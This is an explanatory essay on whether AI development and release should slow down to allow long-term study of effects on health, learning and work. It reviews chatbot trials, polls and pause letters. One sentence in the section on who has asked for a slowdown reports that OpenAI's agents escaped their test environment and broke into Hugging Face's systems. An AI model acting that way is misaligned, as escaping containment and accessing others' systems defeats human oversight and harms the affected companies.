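# Whether AI should slow down for long-term health and social testing, and why competition discourages it

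## What slowing down for long-term testing means

Some researchers, physicians and campaigners argue that companies should build or release artificial intelligence more slowly, so that scientists have time to learn how years of use affect people's health, learning, relationships and work. A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, but a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly, takes months or years to produce a result. Opponents answer that delay also has drawbacks, and that a company or country that waits alone loses its place to a rival.

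Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, is a typical case. It opened in September 2022 and accepted American users from the age of 13. At launch, nobody had yet followed its users for a year. A 14-year-old boy in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming obsessed with an AI companion, according to *Will AI Companion Bots Be Beneficial for Teens* in Communications of the ACM. His mother sued Character.AI. In late 2025, three years after launch, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2026) called the company's steps bold and said long-term research was the most critical need.

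One death cannot tell anyone whether such a product harms or helps the typical teenager. Kelly Merrill, a communication researcher, told Communications of the ACM that companions can relieve loneliness, at least in the short term. Settling the matter would take a comparison, over time, of similar teenagers with and without the chatbot, and by now a great many already have one. Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* gives a figure from the nonprofit Common Sense: 72% have used AI companions, more than half of them regularly or more often than that. (The narrower category has the higher number, so the two surveys evidently count different things.)

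### From training to release

A developer first trains a model. Over weeks or months, a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards answers that human raters, or other models standing in for them, rate highly. Before release, staff score the model on problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, check whether it refuses to help with weapons, and have people attack it with hostile prompts (red-teaming). Developers of frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, also test for hacking skill and signs of deception. The company then releases the model and updates it, often every few weeks or months, so someone who uses the same chatbot for a year may talk to several different models.

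Nearly all of these tests examine the model, using single questions and answers, tasks, or at most simulated conversations. They don't measure users' sleep, mood or friendships. Companies do try new versions on samples of real users, but they commonly measure whether people rate a version highly and come back to it. That measure is awkward for a companion chatbot, because a user who cannot stop coming back would count as a success.

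*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) collected complaints about releasing AI systems for the public to try out from people who had signed a well-known letter calling for a pause. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), contrasted the practice with civil engineering, whose practitioners "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers can load a bridge to its limit in an afternoon, while learning how two years of friendship with an AI affect an adolescent takes two years of observation.

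### Four different proposals

People who want AI to slow down may mean any of four things. One is a pause, in which developers completely stop a defined activity for a time, typically the training of models above a certain size. Another is pacing, which allows training to continue but limits its rate, for instance by capping how much more computing power each new model may use than the last. Both apply to development, which is the training and improving of models, whether or not the public can use them.

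Staged release and evidence gates apply to deployment, the step at which a company makes a model or product available to users. In a staged release, the company opens the product to larger or more vulnerable groups in turn, such as adult volunteers, then all adults, then teenagers. An evidence gate is a rule that allows wider release only once specified evidence meets a threshold set in advance. For example, a regulator might allow under-18s to use a companion chatbot only after a year-long randomized trial, which assigns people at random to use the product or not, found that depression scores rose by no more than a stated amount. A company can also stage a release without an evidence gate, for example by moving on to the next group after three months.

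Developers can slow deployment without slowing development, or the reverse. According to Struckman and Kupiec, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared people would use it to spread fake news and spam. Its researchers kept working on larger models and presented GPT-3 the following year. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed that developers stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would not have affected the use of systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), so existing chatbots could have kept gaining users.

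So a pause in training would do little, at least directly, to help a parent worried about companion chatbots, and an age limit on today's models would do little to address the fear that a future model will escape human control.

### The argument in steps

The case for slowing down to test long-term effects has five premises:

1. Prolonged use of AI products may have serious effects that appear only after months or years.
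2. The tests that developers run before release are too short to find such effects.
3. Once a product is in wide use, its effects are hard to undo.
4. The harm that a delay would avoid exceeds the benefit that it would postpone.
5. Researchers and developers would use the time gained to learn what they need to know.

If all five hold for some product, its developer should slow down.

A test lasting weeks will miss effects that take a year to appear. Finding out whether AI has such effects requires evidence, and there is little for young people. Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways* describes the preliminary research on companions as short-term, mixed and focused on adults. The late effects on young people could therefore be seriously harmful, beneficial or negligible.

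Social media is the usual precedent for the claim that wide use is hard to undo. Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch argue in their newsletter, After Babel, that social media is now so enmeshed in children's lives that removing it has proved very difficult, and that parents and lawmakers still have time to act differently with AI companions. A software company can change or withdraw a product overnight, as Character.AI did with teenagers' open-ended chats, but that doesn't undo a user's habits or give back the time they might have spent learning to get on with other people. How much this matters depends on the size of the effects, which nobody has measured.

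Delay produces no knowledge unless somebody runs a study during it. Studying prolonged use requires some people to use the product first, preferably volunteers whom researchers follow closely, so a complete ban on release would prevent the research meant to justify it. Proponents of long-term testing therefore have a reason to prefer a staged release, which expands only if the evidence supports it, over a blanket halt.

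All five premises concern products in people's hands, so they support slower deployment. The broader demand to slow AI development needs a further claim. It could be that companies replace their models so quickly that every long study describes a product no longer on sale, or that commercial pressure will lead companies to release any finished model whatever the release rules are. Either claim might be true, but a finding that chatbots harm some of their users would not by itself establish it.

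The practical objection is that whoever waits alone falls behind, so a person can accept all five premises and still refuse to go first. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to do the same. Governments reason the same way. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

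### Who has asked for a slowdown, and why

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It warned mainly about propaganda, job losses, and machines that might outnumber, outsmart and replace people. One sentence comes close to demanding testing by saying that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an evidence gate does, but it applies to building the system and sets no threshold. The proposed six-month pause would have been too short for a study that follows users for a year. The signers wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and the institute's staff conceded in their answers to questions that the wider measures they hoped for would take longer.

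No leading developer paused. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month halt. They wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give cautious companies some cover. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Several signers raised concerns much closer to long-term testing than anything in the letter. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, worried about products that present a chatbot as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and the software could unintentionally affect their moods and relationships. The sample is small and includes only people who had signed, so it shows the variety of their motives but little about expert opinion in general.

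The Future of Life Institute has since gone further. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures by its own count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a pause with a condition for ending it, but "broad scientific consensus" is hard to measure, and the condition concerns whether superintelligence can be controlled.

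Physicians made their own appeal in May 2023 in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in BMJ Global Health. The paper is only partly a medical argument for long-term testing. It describes three ways AI could damage health: the manipulation and surveillance of populations, autonomous weapons, and mass unemployment, which doctors already associate with illness. Unemployment most resembles a slow effect, and Federspiel and colleagues remark that nobody knows how people would respond psychologically to a world without work. The three threats do not include prolonged use of chatbots.

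Their demand was also narrower than the publicity suggested. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, issued a press release titled *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, which described a call to stop AI research until governments had properly regulated the technology. But the sentence quoted from the paper by the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living calls for a moratorium on "self-improving artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that could learn the full range of human tasks and improve itself. The moratorium would end when effective regulation was in place, regardless of the results of any study of patients or users.

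People in the AI industry who called for a slowdown in 2026 were mainly concerned about loss of control and cyberattacks, and said little about slow harm to health. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) notes that the company chiefs who asked in September for international cooperation to slow development did so after a series of AI hacking incidents and a warning from a departing Anthropic employee. In one such incident, discussed at the start of Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and the essays of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise focus on AI that speeds up its own development. These are reasons to slow model development even if chatbots are good for everyone who uses them.

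Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though polls only partly show why. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seven months earlier, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the "too fast" share at 63%. In October, another Pew survey found that more people were worried about the speed than before, and sharply more expected AI to harm schooling and the environment (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

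CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The poll also found that 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards, even if these slowed development. The exact percentages deserve some caution. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found that wording changed the numbers considerably, although negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

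None of these questions about pace mentions health or prolonged use, and a respondent who answers "too fast" may be thinking of jobs, rogue agents or a child's homework. Most are also about AI's development. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters about the use of AI, which is closer to deployment, and 6 in 10 also said it was moving too quickly.

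## What studies of prolonged chatbot use have found about health

The case for slowing down starts from the premise that prolonged use of AI may have serious effects that nobody sees at first. Researchers have begun to test for such effects on people's moods, friendships and mental health, mostly in trials lasting two to four weeks. Two teams have followed up with the same adults after a year, and others have tested chatbots built to treat mental illness.

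### What counts as a long-term effect

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls an effect longitudinal if it grows, or first appears, as someone keeps using a system. By this definition, even severe harm from a first conversation is not longitudinal if later conversations leave it unchanged.

One classification divides the effects of prolonged chatbot use into four classes. Socio-affective effects, such as loneliness or emotional dependence on a chatbot, concern feelings and relationships. Cognitive effects include the loss of skills that people stop practising once AI does the work. Epistemic effects are changes in what a person believes, and clinical effects are new or worsening mental illness and addictive use. The classes overlap. For example, a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over several weeks is both epistemic and clinical.

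One of their examples is a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. The user may just be curious about the subject if all ten mentions come in one conversation, but may be getting worse if they are spread over ten weekly conversations. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a safety check that reads each conversation separately cannot tell them apart.

### Adding a companion to someone's day

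People often feel better after talking to a companion chatbot. In the week-long trial in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were less lonely after each daily session than before it, and on most days less lonely than the comparison group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, so the chatbot probably did not cause the gradual decline, though it did cause the relief after each session.

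In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

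Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. But the study did not assign participants to see it that way, so this perception may not have caused the effects, and their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no matching change. Guingrich and Graziano also checked four weeks later whether people had continued with Replika or the word games. The word games were more habit-forming, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

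A chatbot's effects may also look worse when compared with talking to a person than with doing a puzzle. Researchers at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Those students' loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

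### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Other trials gave nearly everyone a chatbot and varied its manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made one language model friendlier or more reserved by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at different strengths. For four weeks, 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

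Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after four weeks of chatbot use. They reported results in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 58th from the bottom. The friendlier versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations relative to the reserved ones, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so a sizeable average effect of friendliness over that period is unlikely. This comparison does not show how either version compares with using no chatbot at all.

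Friendliness did increase attachment. People with the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship, by a similar amount. The researchers also found that 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less, a mismatch between wanting and liking that psychologists associate with dependence. They estimated that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a reserved one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional subjects. The pattern comes from four weeks of ratings and falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

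Participants assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group's was a little better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than harm. The comparison with the parallel study is the weaker part of this argument because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

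Chatbots that flatter users may make human company less satisfying than neutral ones do. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while another group used no AI. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers had preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

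In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that tests new versions by asking users which they prefer would have chosen the flattering style.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole group, but so did time spent with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of these changes.

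People who spoke to ChatGPT ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. Discussing personal subjects left people slightly lonelier than open conversation did, but less dependent. The loneliness differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04. They come from models that hold minutes of use constant, but the voice versions led people to talk for longer, so the results are harder to interpret than a direct comparison of the groups. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of the trial, emotional support from AI also changed where people preferred to seek support, even when they had not chosen to receive it.

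### Heavy users and year-long studies

The better-known result from Fang and colleagues is that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they could not adjust for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that led someone to turn to the chatbot for comfort. The finding is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, and people reporting on the trial can easily mistake it for a causal result.

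*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline, although people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. On this evidence, loneliness probably leads to some chatbot use, but whether that use deepens loneliness depends on how loneliness is measured.

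*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. How intensely someone used the service at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the end reported lower well-being, but this indirect link was very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

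Zhang and colleagues measured companionship with people only in the second survey, at the same time as final well-being, so they cannot say which came first. They also lost 63% of their sample, mainly because people had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but no adjustment can show how the people who dropped out fared.

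Studies that survey people only once are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had little human contact. Among the users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. Differences in culture, age or recruitment could explain the conflicting results.

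### Taking AI away

Researchers can hardly require people to use a chatbot heavily for a year, but they can ask existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

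Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Their mood, broader well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use, without romance or role-play, displaces some human contact. The effect is small, and volunteers who know they have given up AI may expect to feel better. The trial is also better evidence about the habits of established users than about what would happen to a newcomer. Two weeks after it ended, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

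### Chatbots built for therapy

The largest measured effects on health are benefits. Therabot is a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built to treat mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half received Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed people who used it, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

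That percentage compares people with their own earlier scores, and depressed people often improve without treatment. By the eighth week, scores had fallen by about 8 points among people using Therabot and about 4 among those on the waiting list, so roughly half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining difference is large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations, and several times the size of any harm in the trials of general chatbots.

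A trial in JAMA Network Open compared 12 weeks of conversational AI with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students, which is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list. The students who used the AI ended with lower anxiety, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). In JMIR Mental Health, Kuta and colleagues (2026) reported that users of a therapy chatbot did somewhat better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers thought a larger and longer trial might be needed.

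These results don't establish that companion apps have the same benefit, because therapy trials recruit people who are already unwell and have room to improve, and their chatbots follow established treatments. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit when participants discussed their feelings with a general-purpose model for a month. But the therapy trials do show that prolonged chatbot use covers too many kinds of use to have a single effect on health.

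### Delusions, deaths and other rare crises

An event that affects one user in ten thousand will almost never occur in a trial of a few hundred people, so the evidence on rare crises comes from case reports, lawsuits and companies' own counts. Mitchell and colleagues cite case studies in which months of conversation led people to take harmful actions. They also cite research in which a long conversation history was enough to make models give delusional answers.

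A delusion might grow when a user states a false belief and the model agrees. That exchange becomes part of the input for the model's next answer, which makes the model more likely to agree again. A case report can document this process in one person, but it cannot show how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

Lawsuits have similar limits. The family of the Orlando boy sued Character.AI, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide. Chat logs in such cases are valuable evidence about the product because they can prove what a chatbot wrote. Proving what caused a death is much harder, and a lawsuit's initial claims about the cause come from only one side.

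In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

OpenAI's alarming estimates count people in crisis who talk to ChatGPT, whatever caused the crisis. If about 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, which is close to published estimates, then 200,000 of 800 million users would have one every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would tell it about their beliefs. To find out whether ChatGPT causes psychosis, researchers would have to compare the rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use it, or compare the rates before and after a change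 to the product. OpenAI's estimates included no such comparison.

Without a comparison, these totals are not evidence that ChatGPT is harmless either. Nobody could tell from them whether it caused another 10,000 cases a year or talked thousands of people out of suicide.

### Children and adolescents

The trials above recruited adults or university students, so their results may not apply to teenagers. About 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, according to surveys that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. A 13-year-old is still learning how to make friends and repair a quarrel, which a 40-year-old already knows how to do. If chatbots affect that learning, the effect might not show up on a loneliness scale for years.

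Assigning children to spend months with an AI companion that might harm them would be hard to justify, so some researchers simulate the children instead. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to simulate users aged 3 to 29 in 30 days of conversation with six AI models. The program updated each simulated user's psychological state every day and scored how safely the model behaved, from 0 to 4. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, most of all for adolescents, and that a stable estimate takes about 20 simulated days.

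The study's main measure is open to some doubt. It is the share of simulated users for whom the average score up to a given day was at least as high as the score on day one. Every user passes on day one by definition, and by day 30 the share still passing was between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. But if scores varied randomly around a constant level, roughly half of the averages would fall below the first day's score even if no model got worse. The gap between age groups was also small. On a summary of the whole 30 days, where a lower number means that more risk became apparent late, adolescents scored 51.3 and young adults 56.1.

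Simulation is a reasonable way to test how a model behaves in the fourth week of a conversation with someone who claims to be 14. It costs little and puts no child at risk. It cannot show how the conversation affects a child, because the child is simulated by software. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated people drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods, often follow stereotypes, and cannot reveal kinds of harm absent from their training data.

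### How late the effects appear

Some effects appear without prolonged use. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a single flattering conversation affected people's intentions. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot's appeal as a source of advice, relative to friends and family, rose early on and then stayed higher. A company that tested for either effect could detect it in a week.

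Other effects did take time to appear. In the work by Kirk and colleagues, people wanted AI companionship more after a month of conversations with a friendly AI, but not a month after a single conversation. People assigned to emotional subjects relied on the AI more than those assigned to politics, and this gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Sadness at parting also grew, although most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness most among people who had used ChatGPT longest. That would fit an effect that builds up over years, but early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways.

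Benefits can also fade, and a brief test would have overstated those in the British trial. The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones at the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and the improvement in people's mood also shrank.

The increases over these weeks were mostly in attachment and reliance. Average mental health barely changed, and the two year-long studies found links that were small or depended on the measure. Neither study included minors, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. The idea that serious effects may appear late is therefore still plausible, but it rests more on the early growth of attachment and the shortage of long studies than on any late harm researchers have measured.

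## What is known about learning, skills and work

The studies of loneliness and depression measured a chatbot's effects on its user. In schools and workplaces, AI can also affect people who don't use it. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) describes a course at Brown University that prohibited AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm exam. The professor then moved the final exam to a supervised room. Many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%. Any student who obeyed the ban competed with AI-written answers on the midterm and then had to take a supervised final because of what classmates had done.

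### Individual and social effects

An individual effect is a change in a person caused by their own use of AI. A social effect is caused by other people's use, often because a school, an employer or a market has adjusted to it.

Most randomized trials measure individual effects. Researchers subtract the average result of people without AI from the average of people with it, so the difference excludes anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose AI lets a firm do with eight junior analysts what used to take ten. A trial that gave AI to five of the ten would correctly find that those five got more work done, but it would not show that two of the jobs will disappear once everybody has the tool.

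Researchers can detect some social effects by assigning whole classrooms, schools or towns to use AI or not. For example, a teacher's use of AI can affect students. In one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching, students found AI-assisted classes less interesting and felt less motivated to learn, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. But if a whole country adopts a product within months, there is no comparable group left without it. Researchers then have to compare different occupations, or the same place before and after adoption, and other things will have changed too.

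### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 gave students an AI tutor and got a sizeable gain, a small gain and a loss.

The sizeable gain was in Sierra Leone, in a trial reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Google's chatbot in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, using a mode that mostly asks guiding questions, and the teacher led a discussion afterwards. The other teachers had the same training but taught as usual. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with AI.

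Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, partly because typical progress there is slow. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be slight. Students who started ahead gained the most. Google makes the product, but it hired an outside firm to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used the AI.

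*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose which grades would spend their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the website achieves without AI.

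The trial is better evidence about practice software than about AI, because the students seldom used the tutor. The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

The University of Maryland tested its own study assistant, built on a model from OpenAI, before offering it to 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses for a semester. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations.

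Only about 15% of the students ever opened the tool. If they accounted for the whole loss in grades, their own grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such a large effect from so little use is hard to believe.

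One possible explanation is a social effect, in which instructors or students behaved differently because the assistant was there. Another is chance, since the trial randomized only thirty instructors, each with their own habits in grading and using the course website. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, but it is good evidence that most students will ignore an optional one. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, said the study gave no clear findings, and that the university has kept the wider release on hold.

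### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is who decided when to use the AI. In Sierra Leone the teacher did, and 69% of students reached the 12-hour target. In Tennessee and Maryland, students had to ask for help themselves, and most didn't.

The comparison groups also differed. The Sierra Leonean students without AI had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo practised on other software. A tutor can help more in the first setting. The classes in Sierra Leone also got pair work and a new lesson structure along with the chatbot, so the gains may not all be due to the AI.

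The tools also differed in how readily they gave answers. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, and Khanmigo is designed to withhold answers. Maryland's assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had tutoring mode on at the end of the semester.

University students can benefit from AI when it is used differently. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students typically took on paper under supervision. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, but it excludes a loss like the one in Maryland. I think how teachers organized the use of AI matters more here than the students' age.

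Google replaced the model behind Gemini for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and students carried on with the new one. The trial therefore tested a way of teaching with whatever model was current, which may be more useful to a school than a test of a single model.

### Performance with AI and after it is gone

Students can do better work with AI while learning less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, the students practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Some practised with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The plain version raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exams than students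 who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exams as those who had practised without it.

A company that measured only how well students did while using its product would have judged both versions successful. The students were poor judges of their own learning, since those who used the plain version did not think they had learned less.

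Students who learn with AI can still do well when tested without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Students may learn more from asking a chatbot to explain a new subject than from asking it to solve an exercise.

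*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford University review published in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in schools could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. An earlier edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), had counted 20 such papers, many about short-term results. The evidence is growing quickly, but much of it still comes from experiments too short to show the effects of a year of use.

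Adding up the published results can mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies. All 39 favoured AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them. Deming read 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He doubts that researchers are hiding many bad results, because the share of positive findings was about the same among the 14 studies whose plans he could confirm were public in advance. But 14 studies are too few to tell, because with 9 positive results the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 87%.

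### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

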